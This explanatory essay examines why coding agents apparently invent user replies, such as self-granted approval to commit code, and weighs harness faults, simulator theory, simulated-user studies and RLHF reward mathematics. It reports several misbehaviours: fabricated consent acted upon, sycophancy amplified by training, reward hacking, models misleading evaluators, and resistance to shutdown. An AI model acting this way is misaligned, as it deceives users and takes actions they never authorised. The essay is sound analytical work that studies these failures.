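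The same probes partly support the idea that role labels have less effect in a long conversation. Developers had already noticed that models follow long system messages less reliably towards the end. Ye and colleagues found that the further a token was from the start of the text, the less the models' activity marked it as system text, and that inserting fresh system markers made no difference. They reported this only for the system role. For user turns, the evidence is that Dwyer's readers had the impression that mix-ups happen when a conversation nears its maximum length. Mix-ups don't require a long conversation, since Opus 5 lost track of the boundary in conversations that consisted of three dashes.

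### The harness or the model

Dwyer has changed his view of what causes the error. In January 2026 he described Claude as confused about whose turn it was, and suspected that it had started using more subagents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a job. In April he first blamed the harness, but he stopped treating that as settled after readers reported similar mix-ups elsewhere, including on ChatGPT's website.

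The case for the harness as the cause is stronger than those reports suggest. Claude Code did count some automatic messages as keyboard input, and Cursor did insert a message that nobody had sent. In both commit cases, the invented approval came right after notices from background work. If the harness had held those notices until the user replied, Claude would have had no occasion to write either approval.

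But the model composes the message, not the harness. The blogger's tests of Opus 5 involved no coding harness, and the model still invented a user and then helped that user. *What Claude Saw Below* describes how something similar happened on Claude's website to Nicholls, a researcher who studies delusions associated with AI. Nicholls sent messages that broke off after the words "see the below". Claude's replies included an imaginary user's request for a darker version of a story about a duck, and a dialogue with its speakers labelled "Human" and "Assistant". Whenever Nicholls asked a follow-up question, Claude insisted that Nicholls had written the text, as it had with Dwyer.

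The invented users in these replies often sounded like Claude and used its favourite words, such as "load-bearing". This counts slightly against the theory that models judge who wrote a message by how it sounds, although a message written from the user's point of view may sound enough like a user despite its vocabulary. The evidence is also a limited guide to the coding cases, because Nicholls found the effect mainly in Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, with messages designed to look unfinished, whereas the best-documented commit involved Opus 4.6 and an ordinary question.

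Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, doesn't mention invented user messages, so it doesn't settle the matter. It followed weeks of complaints about Claude Code, which it traces to three changes in Anthropic's products, not in the model. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and restored the higher setting on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep replies short made Claude's coding worse.

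The dates rule out most of these changes as explanations of the known cases. Dwyer's draft went online in January, before any of the changes. The commit in Janus's project, on 16 March, came after the cut in reasoning but before the deletion bug. Less reasoning might have made Claude more likely to answer its own question, but Anthropic doesn't connect the two. The approval at the end of March could have involved the deletion bug, but only if the session had been idle for an hour.

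The harness and the model are probably both at fault. The harness restarts the model when only the user should speak, the model writes the user's line, and the harness fails to catch it. A record of the raw tokens would show how much each contributed. If Claude wrote a genuine marker for the user's turn, the server should have stopped it. If Claude wrote "Yes, go ahead and commit!" as plain text in its own turn, the markers were intact and Claude had switched to writing as the user. The public transcripts show the messages as the software displayed them, so they don't show which of these happened.

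The harness can also influence whether a model asks. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, reports finding a conditionally included passage in Claude Code's program file that tells the model to carry out reversible actions without asking permission and describes the user as unavailable. An agent with that instruction has less reason to ask, and so less reason to invent an answer, but if it does ask, it already has grounds to expect no reply.

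Any of these faults, whether a missed stop token, a plain-text "Human:" or a badly timed notice, would let the model write "No, leave it for now" as easily as "Yes, go ahead". On other occasions the model invented a worried cook and somebody with a story about a duck. The faults explain why a user turn appeared when no user had spoken. Why the invented user agreed depends on what the model had learned to expect users to say, and on whether it learned this from ordinary text or from training on approval.

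## Simulator theory and whether the simulated user is too agreeable

The simplest explanation for why a simulated user agrees is that real users usually do. If, as simulator theory holds, goals belong only to the characters a model plays, this explanation is complete, because the model can write a user who says "Yes, go ahead" without wanting approval itself.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

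The pseudonymous writer janus set out the theory in 2022, and Marks and colleagues name janus among the people who had their idea before them. (The writer is not Daniel Janus, the programmer whose session contained the invented commit message.)

The argument rests on the fact that a model's predictions during pretraining can't change the text it sees later. After each prediction, the model continues from the real text, whatever it predicted. It therefore can't make its task easier by steering a story towards a predictable ending, and it gets no chance to learn that a cheerful reply leads to better results than a rude one.

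Many of the people in the text have goals. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. The network doesn't have to want anything to write this, just as the laws of physics have no ambitions even though they govern everything an ambitious person does. With a different opening, the network would have written a David who stood aside for Linda.

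In simulator theory, a model that writes a user's reply only has to predict text well enough that sampling one token after another produces something the user might have typed. It doesn't have to reproduce the user's thoughts, although the word "simulator" can suggest that it does.

A base model can play any character, but companies want a single dependable one. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers specified this character, the Assistant, so thinly that models had to fill in much of it. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist added that most of the noticeable traits of today's assistants were either early choices by developers, perhaps thoughtless ones, or details that the models supplied. A user whose messages the model invents is even less defined. Companies describe at length how the Assistant should behave, but the user could be anyone, and the model has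 little besides the conversation to go on.

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, develops simulator theory further. It treats post-training as evidence about what the Assistant, one of the model's characters, is like. Each training example makes the model more inclined to play the sort of character that would give that answer to that prompt.

This explains some otherwise puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for people who had asked for ordinary code, it also began to express a wish to harm humans, presumably because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The same training didn't have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, because complying with such a request isn't a sign of malice.

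Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside models that appear when a model reads about sycophantic or sarcastic people. When they add one of these patterns artificially, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic too. The model evidently uses the same internal patterns to represent the Assistant and other characters. Marks and colleagues don't extend this point to the user, but it seems to follow that training that strengthens a trait in the Assistant could also strengthen it in a user the model invents.

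### The objection from reinforcement learning

The argument that the predictor has no preferences about outcomes depends on pretraining, where the model's output has no consequences. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write text that scores well, even if nobody would have written it. So the argument can't show that a model has no such preferences after reinforcement learning.

People sympathetic to the theory accept at least part of this. *preface to simulacra and simulators*, an introduction to janus's ideas, says that RLHF "foiled some of Janus's old frameworks" because developers began rewarding models for acting out stable personalities. The problem has grown since then, as companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues list as an open question whether models will follow a character less closely as this training increases.

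One answer is that reinforcement learning may change which character appears without giving the network goals of its own. The RLHF Book's *shoggoths* traces this idea to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2023 that punishing a simulator for playing bad characters leaves you with a simulator that only plays the helpful, honest and harmless Assistant.

Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. In the first, the network is like a masked shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. It has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. In the second, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulated person and has no stake in what happens to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how close real models are to either extreme.

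A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay raised a problem for the simpler versions of simulator theory. Models sometimes cheat their graders or resist being shut down, but when asked, the Assistant says it would do neither. Training may therefore have produced something other than the character the developers described. The commenter acknowledged that the mismatch might only reflect how incoherent that description was.

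The two views have different implications for invented consent. If the network is like an operating system, it should write the user's reply impartially, however eager the Assistant is to continue. If training has given the network a preference for certain outcomes, that preference could affect everything it writes, including the user's lines. An intermediate possibility is that the network has no goals but has become so used to playing the Assistant that it plays every other character in a similar way.

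### What the theory predicts for an invented reply

If an invented reply is only a prediction, it should match what real users say at the same point. Suppose that 80% of the replies people type to "Shall I commit?" amount to yes and 20% amount to no. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If a model gives yes a probability of q, its average penalty in training is

loss(q) = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

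If four in five replies are a yes, a model's average loss is lowest when it gives yes a probability of 0.8, where the loss is about 0.50 in natural logarithms. At 99%, the loss would be about 0.93, because the model would give a probability of only 1% to the one reply in five that is a no. Pretraining thus penalises a model for expecting more approval than people give.

How often the model writes "yes" depends on how the software picks tokens. The invented user agrees 80% of the time if the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, but every time if it always picks the most likely reply, even though the prediction is the same. Many systems fall in between by using a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the 80% becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. A model could therefore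 approve its own proposals almost every time and still be predicting accurately, without seeking approval.

Even a perfect prediction of what users type would overstate how many of them consent. Suppose an agent asks 100 people a question, and 60 type yes, 15 type no and 25 close the window without answering. Yes makes up 80% of the typed replies, but only 60% of the people have agreed. Such silence is common, and Naous and colleagues note that users typically just leave when they have finished with a conversation. A transcript contains no reply from someone who left, so when a model trained on transcripts writes a user's reply, it draws on the people who answered. If an agent has had no reply, its user may well be one of those who left without answering.

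A good prediction would also depend on the particular user. After an hour of Janus's approvals, the right probability of another yes might be 95% or more, but it would be much lower if the user had just complained about careless commits.

When the simulated user hasn't been asked a question, the theory predicts a different sort of message, usually a request, because that is what real users mostly send. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the user turns in a large collection of real conversations into six kinds. Turns that started something new or refined the current task made up 81.4%. The other four kinds included accepting an answer and correcting a mistake.

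The recorded cases fit this reasonably well. The two commit messages answered a question from Claude. Where Claude hadn't asked one, the invented users mostly requested things, such as publishing an article, shutting down another machine or making a story about a duck darker. If they had mostly thanked Claude for its good work, the cases would have been much harder to explain with simulator theory.

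The message's wording fits this explanation less well. A predictor given an hour of Janus's "Continue" and "Yes please" should have produced more of the same, without the praise that Claude added. Sampling sometimes produces unlikely text, but this message departs from Janus's habits in much the same way that chat models depart from real people when researchers ask them to play users.

### Chat models in the role of the user

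Developers test their assistants on simulated users, which are usually chat models instructed to behave like a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises a growing body of work that has found these simulated users too predictable, cooperative and well organised.

Naous and colleagues compared such chat models with models they had trained to act as users. They took 384,336 conversations between real people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o write a short summary of what each person wanted. They then trained base versions of Llama to produce the person's messages, given the summary and the conversation so far. They also added a special token that let the model end the conversation. The larger of the resulting models, UserLM-8b, has eight billion parameters.

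One test by Naous and colleagues comes close to measuring whether the simulated user is too agreeable. The user first asks a factual question, such as who sang "I'm a Nut". A scripted assistant replies that it isn't sure and suggests something else, such as exploring unusual musical instruments. The model being tested then writes the user's next message, and GPT-4o judges whether the user has turned down the suggestion and kept to the original question. The test used 2,000 questions.

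In a second test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the scripted assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user who wanted to know the answer couldn't give one, so a simulated user who does has taken on the assistant's role. In a third comparison, Naous and colleagues used software to estimate how likely simulated opening messages were to have been written by a human.

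| Who writes as the user | Keeps to the original question | Stays in the user's role | Average score as human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat version | 55% | 78% | under 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 78% | 63% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 80% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 39% | 3% |
| UserLM-8b | 95% | 94% | 80% |
| Real people | no figure | no figure | 90% |

When simulating a user, GPT-4o abandoned the user's question in 29% of cases, compared with 5% for UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues suggest that this is related to sycophancy, because chat models tend to please whoever they are talking to, but the test can't confirm this. Being an assistant also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini, another chat model, kept to its question nearly as often as UserLM-8b did.

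The lack of a figure for real people is a more serious limitation. Some people who ask an idle question about a song would happily read about strange instruments instead. If 15% of them would, GPT-4o is too agreeable and UserLM-8b is too stubborn. The chat models mostly gave way more often than models trained on users' messages, but we don't know how far either group is from the rate for real people.

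The test also doesn't show that post-training caused the difference, because it didn't include a plain base model. Naous and colleagues did include one when they measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Given the summaries, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 41 on real users' messages from a separate set of conversations, the chat version 36, and UserLM-8b 7. The chat version was slightly better than the base version at predicting what users would say, perhaps because it was more familiar with the format of a chat, so post-training evidently hadn't destroyed its knowledge of users. But user models trained from the chat versions did worse than those trained from the base versions, which suggests that the assistant's habits were hard to remove.

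### Users who push back too little or leave too soon

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) later compared simulated users with real ones directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used a test in which an agent deals with the customers of an airline and an online shop. The customers are normally simulated, but the researchers had 451 people play them instead and compared the results with those of 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

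In the study, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a simulated customer were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. People also wrote more very short messages (29.0%, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o). When things weren't going well, people tended to complain ("This is ridiculous"), while the simulated customers were more inclined to try another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, and people did so in 8.4% of theirs. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

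This is stronger evidence of excessive agreeableness than the song test because it has a human baseline, but it still calls for some caution. Zhou and colleagues identified politeness and changes of approach by searching for particular words and phrases, and they counted these across all messages, not only those that followed an agent's mistake. The people were also paid to play a role, and someone who has really lost a booking might be ruder. None of the tasks involved code, and a programmer answering "Shall I commit?" has less reason to complain than a stranded passenger.

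UserLM-8b scored only 62 out of 100 for overall resemblance to the human customers, compared with 76 for the best simulator and about 93 when one group of people was compared with another. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. UserLM-8b was built from a base model and never trained as an assistant, so evidently a model can confuse the customer and agent roles without assistant training.

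Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations from the customer's point of view. It rated the agent far higher than people did on human-likeness, higher on willingness to use it again, and slightly lower on whether it had completed the task. A general tendency to expect approval should have raised the task-completion rating too.

Wang and colleagues describe a more direct case of a simulated user being too agreeable. A user states a requirement, the assistant's answer breaks it, and the simulated user accepts the answer where a real one would object. To fix this, they trained a simulator that is told before each message what kind of move to make. It followed these instructions 86.6% of the time. Without instructions, GPT-4o made the same kind of move as the real user in only 51.2% of cases, and the base version of Llama 3 8B did so in 40.3%. On this measure, too, the chat model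 was no worse than the base model at anticipating users, although GPT-4o is much stronger in general.

A simulated user can also be too easily satisfied. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that as tasks become more complicated, simulated users forget some of what they came for and end the conversation early. The invented user in Dwyer's flight search also stopped too soon. This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Naous and colleagues that chat models playing users hardly ever ended a conversation when the real person had. But the tasks were different, and a simulator that has lost track of what its user wants could make either mistake.

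Zheng and colleagues' remedy supports this reading. They gave the simulator a list of what the user still had to do, which it had to update before writing each message. On the shopping tasks, this raised a combined score for faithful behaviour from 73.1 to 91.3 with the largest model they tried. If simulated users gave up early mainly because the model was too agreeable, a to-do list would probably have helped less.

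Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that when a simulator lacks information about the person it is playing, it makes assumptions and drifts towards a generic user. They had a model describe real users, compared the resulting simulations with the original conversations, and used the differences to improve the descriptions. After ten rounds, the average fidelity score had risen from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10 with the same simulators, so much of the blandness came from missing information. A coding agent with an hour of the user's real messages in its context has more information than a short description provides, which makes missing information a less plausible explanation for the chatty tone of the invented commit message.

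Telling a model how people behave may not be enough to make it act like them. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on what they had learned about human customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Borrowed manners or expected approval

These studies make it plausible that a chat model will invent a user who is more agreeable than the real one. Simulator theory in its basic form doesn't predict this, because an accurate predictor would write users as they are. If a model does this, something has probably distorted its predictions, possibly training that taught it to expect approval.

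The other possible explanation is that the Assistant's manner carries over into the user's lines. The Assistant is polite and thorough and goes along with reasonable suggestions, so a model that has spent its post-training in that role may write everyone that way. This explains more of the evidence. If the Assistant is in effect still speaking, we would expect simulated users to answer their own quiz questions, as GPT-4o's did 61% of the time, and to write prose that software easily recognises as a machine's. A learned expectation of approval would not explain either. The invented users on Claude's website who shared its habit of using the word "load-bearing" also support this explanation.

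Leakage can explain the simulated user's agreement as well as its tone. The Assistant usually agrees when someone proposes a sensible next step. If the model asks "Shall I commit this progress?" and then writes the user's reply in the Assistant's manner, the reply will tend to be yes, whether or not the model has any expectation about how people judge its work.

Leakage is a weaker explanation for the invented users who issued new orders. Naous and colleagues found that in simulated coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o as the user hardly ever added a demand that wasn't part of its brief, while UserLM-8b often did. The message that told Claude to deploy Dwyer's article and the late-March approval that also chose a new default opponent are more like UserLM-8b's users in this respect. Both messages combined the Assistant's courtesy with a real user's habit of asking for more. Leakage may explain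 the courtesy, and ordinary prediction may explain the requests.

The simulation studies also differ from the recorded cases in why the model writes the user's words. In most of the studies, a chat model is told to act as a user and writes the user's message as its own reply. The Assistant is then imitating a user, and its own manner is almost certain to show. When Claude Code continues past a question and writes the user's answer, nobody has asked it to imitate a user. It may draw more directly on what it knows about users, so the Assistant's manner could affect the answer much less. None of these studies compared how a base model, a chat model and real people reply to a request for permission, which would show whether the model invents approval too often.

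Even if leakage explained everything, training on approval could still be partly responsible. The Assistant may be agreeable because human raters preferred agreeable answers. If that agreeableness spread to the users it invents, the raters' preferences would have made confabulated consent more common without teaching the model to expect approval. Training an assistant in conversation with simulated users could have a similar effect. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* points out that these simulated users are generally role-playing chat models. For an assistant trained with them, predicting a yes would be reasonable, because they did say yes more often than people do.

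## What a model learns from a reward that predicts human approval

During RLHF, a second model scores each answer a chat model writes by predicting how much people would like it. Training on these scores can turn a modest preference among raters into a strong habit in the chat model, depending on one setting. But we can't tell from the mathematics whether the chat model has learned anything about the people whose approval it earns.

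### From comparisons to a score

Raters choose between two answers, but training needs a score for one answer at a time. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for language models. Every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

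P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring of two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Developers usually build the reward model by copying the chat model, adding a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusting the copy until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

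The score therefore summarises how often people chose one kind of answer over another, but not why. If agreeing with a mistaken user scores 1 more than correcting them, raters chose agreement about three times in four. They may have liked the tone or made the same mistake themselves. The score can also be the same whether everyone leans slightly towards agreement or most people insist on it and the rest object.

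### How far the reward moves the model

Developers then train the chat model to score highly without moving too far from where it started. They look for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

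As an invented example, suppose that for some prompt the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time and candidly disagrees otherwise. Agreement scores 1 and disagreement scores 0. With β at 0.5, the starting model's total, its reward minus the penalty, is 0.20. Raising agreement to 65% increases the total to 0.41 because the extra reward outweighs the penalty. At 93% the total falls to 0.30, and a model that always agreed would score slightly lower than the starting model.

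The best possible model has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. To prove that π* is optimal, we rearrange the formula to get r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

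In the example with β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight on agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4. That weight rises from 0.2 to 1.48 while the weight on disagreement stays at 0.8, so the probability of agreement rises from 20% to about 65%. With β at 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, and the probability rises to about 93%. Both results come from the same raters, who preferred agreement only 73% of the time.

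In pretraining, a model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 80% when 80% of people say yes. RLHF doesn't train the model to match such proportions, so if the penalty is weak enough, the model will almost always give the answer that raters preferred, even if they preferred it only slightly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to show that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. If the penalty is strong, this means that the behaviour becomes more common when answers that show it score higher on average. If the penalty is weak, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even when agreeable answers score lower on average. The researchers also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a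 wrong answer, and agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

The rule also means that training changes little where the starting model is nearly certain. If the model initially agreed only 0.1% of the time, a multiplier of 7.4 would raise this to about 0.7%. An answer that started at zero probability would stay there. Real training only approximates the formula, but it too can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes gives.

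### Earning approval without representing an approver

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The ideal result of RLHF is then the text the starting model would produce if it were conditioned on the text being good, where "good" means whatever the reward model scores highly.

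This fits simulator theory, because a model trained on approval could still be a predictor, now predicting the kind of text that people approve of. But the argument depends on the weight of the penalty, β. As β approaches zero, the starting model matters less, and the formula puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could have given, however rarely it would have given them.

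Rafailov and colleagues point out that the formula also works in reverse, so comparing a trained model's probabilities with its starting model's gives the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. They used this to train models directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Any model that reaches the optimum therefore contains a prediction of approval in a sense, although extracting it requires both models, and the trained model may contain nothing that corresponds to a rater or an opinion. A model that has only picked up a habit of agreeing would give the same implied scores as one that works out what raters would like.

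Højmark and colleagues cite an example of the same ambiguity in a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, and nobody could have told the difference from its performance while the coin stayed there.

Similarly, if raters preferred agreement on every training prompt, the reward would not favour a network that estimates what raters like over one that simply agrees. Højmark and colleagues try to tell such networks apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

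The range of tasks in training may still matter. People want different things from a poem, a medical explanation and a bug fix, so a model that relied on separate habits would need many of them to score well on every task. Estimating what the grader wants might be simpler, especially since pretraining has already taught the model a good deal about what people like. It is therefore plausible that broad training produces some representation of approval, but a large collection of habits might work just as well.

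### When more predicted approval makes answers worse

The reward model's predictions are less reliable for answers unlike those the raters compared. Training a chat model hard enough against the reward model can keep raising the measured reward while the real quality of the answers levels off or falls. This is called overoptimization, and the standard study of it is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

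Measuring it with people would have required an enormous number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They treated its judgements as the truth and trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a chat model's answers against a small reward model and checked how the gold model scored them.

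They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the chat model itself. The gold scores followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in the RLHF objective, and each curve has its own α and β.) Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks when d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start.

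Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They attribute α and β mainly to different errors. The reward model makes random mistakes, and optimisation favours answers whose scores those mistakes raise, so part of any high score is luck. This lowers α but wouldn't by itself make the answers worse. They think the decline, and so β, comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep favouring length after it stops helping.

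Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The penalty didn't give better answers at the same distance from the starting model, but Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

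*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits models trained directly on comparisons, using the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of rating data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

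√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Since √K is the same as d, the improvement at first grows in proportion to distance, as in the earlier work. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that ratings have sharply diminishing returns. Where data is the limit, doubling the improvement would require raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power.

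A reward model may therefore predict approval poorly in the situations that matter for invented consent. Raters presumably compared few hour-long coding sessions, and fewer still in which an assistant had written the user's reply. A model's behaviour in such a session might reflect responses that the reward model wrongly scored highly elsewhere, rather than anything a person would like.

### Approval without correctness

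In these synthetic experiments the gold model is right by definition, but real raters can be wrong. A chat model might learn to exploit both their mistakes and the reward model's.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this with human evaluators. They used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. The evaluators judged each model's work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The share they accepted as correct rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across experiments, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. When the programs from before and after training were both wrong, evaluators accepted 30% of the earlier ones and 48% of the later ones.

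The programming result also seems to show a model anticipating its judges, but there is another possible explanation. In training, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests in a collection. Some incorrect programs later passed every test that the evaluators wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. Wen and colleagues suggested that the model might have learned to predict them. However, people often write simple tests, and a model that handles simple inputs and neglects hard ones would pass them without predicting anything.

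Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the study's training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering experiments. They used a newer model, gave both models the full stories and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat as it had in the original. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment, although they found that the latter had also cut off about a third of its problems. So the original figures are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the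 general danger, and accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

A successor, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that training can raise approval while making answers less honest. After RLHF, the evaluator gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured became more common, including empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. The increases were smaller on a benchmark of political neutrality, between 4% and 10%. The results don't show that a model intended to mislead anyone.

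### How an invented "yes" could earn reward

A model can't earn a real user's approval by writing the approval itself. In ordinary RLHF, the score comes after the model finishes its reply, and a reply that included the user's thanks would probably look like a mistake. If a training conversation includes a user's reply, masking usually excludes that reply from the loss.

Reinforcement learning for agents also uses masking. *ReToolSQL* (2026) and *VerlTool* (2025), which train agents to use databases and other tools, mask whatever the tools return. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, an agent trained without the mask learns to invent its surroundings, including confirmation screens.

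Such a mistake could teach a model to write a user's "yes" without any reward, because users often say yes. Some developers also leave out part of the mask on purpose. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) trains agents to predict the output of the commands they run, arguing that standard training discards this useful information. The method covers terminal output but not what users say, so it wouldn't directly teach a model to invent consent.

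But masking doesn't exclude an approval that the model invents, because the mask depends on which tokens the model generated, regardless of their content. If an agent writes "Human: yes, go ahead" in its own turn, the training software treats those words like any others the agent wrote, and reward can make them more likely.

How much credit the words receive depends on the method. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each task several times. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) explains that the software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every token in the attempt. It does not estimate which tokens deserved the credit.

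Suppose an agent attempts a coding task eight times with nobody there to answer questions, and the grader checks only whether the code was committed. In six attempts, the agent asks "Shall I commit this?" and stops, so it scores 0. In one, it asks, writes "Yes, go ahead" itself, commits the code and scores 1. In the last, it commits without asking and also scores 1. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful attempt about +1.7 and each unsuccessful one about −0.6.

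Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including the invented "Yes". It also makes the tokens in the other six attempts less likely, including the end marker that the agent correctly wrote after its question. The model becomes less likely to stop after asking a question and more likely to answer it for the user, even though nothing in the calculation refers to a user or to consent.

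This can happen only if the agent invents an approval at least once during training. *Where RL Breaks* points out that a model trained this way learns only from continuations it samples. If all eight attempts had stopped at the question, their scores would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from them. But even a rare slip might occur many times over a large training run, and a slip that led to a high score would become more frequent.

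The same process would favour invented approvals over invented refusals. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the formula for the RLHF optimum to an agent's whole run instead of a single answer. Suppose the starting model invents an approval four times as often as a refusal, and only the approvals lead to a finished task and a score of 1. With β at 0.25, the formula multiplies the odds of an approval by about 55, so the model would invent roughly 220 approvals for every refusal. A model could therefore learn to invent approval far more often than people give it, without expecting anyone to approve.

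### Why the model would keep asking

The agent that committed without asking is a problem for this argument. It earned the same reward with less effort, and committing without asking is probably much more common at the start than inventing a reply. If reward makes both behaviors more common by the same factor, committing without asking stays more common. We should then expect such training to produce more agents that rarely ask than agents that ask and answer themselves.

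For a model to invent permission, something must lead it to keep asking for permission rather than simply act. Other training might reward asking, because human raters like an assistant that checks before it acts. A grader might also look for a question followed by a "yes" in the transcript without checking who wrote the "yes". Reward from such a grader would strengthen both the habit of asking and the habit of inventing the answer.

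Graders that check only results have a related weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that they can't tell real reasoning from text that merely looks like reasoning, because both can end in the right answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this using explanations of rule-based decisions. The rules were written as code, so a program could check the reasons as well as the decision. A grader that looked only at the decision chose the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A grader that looks only at the finished code has the same difficulty telling real permission from invented permission.

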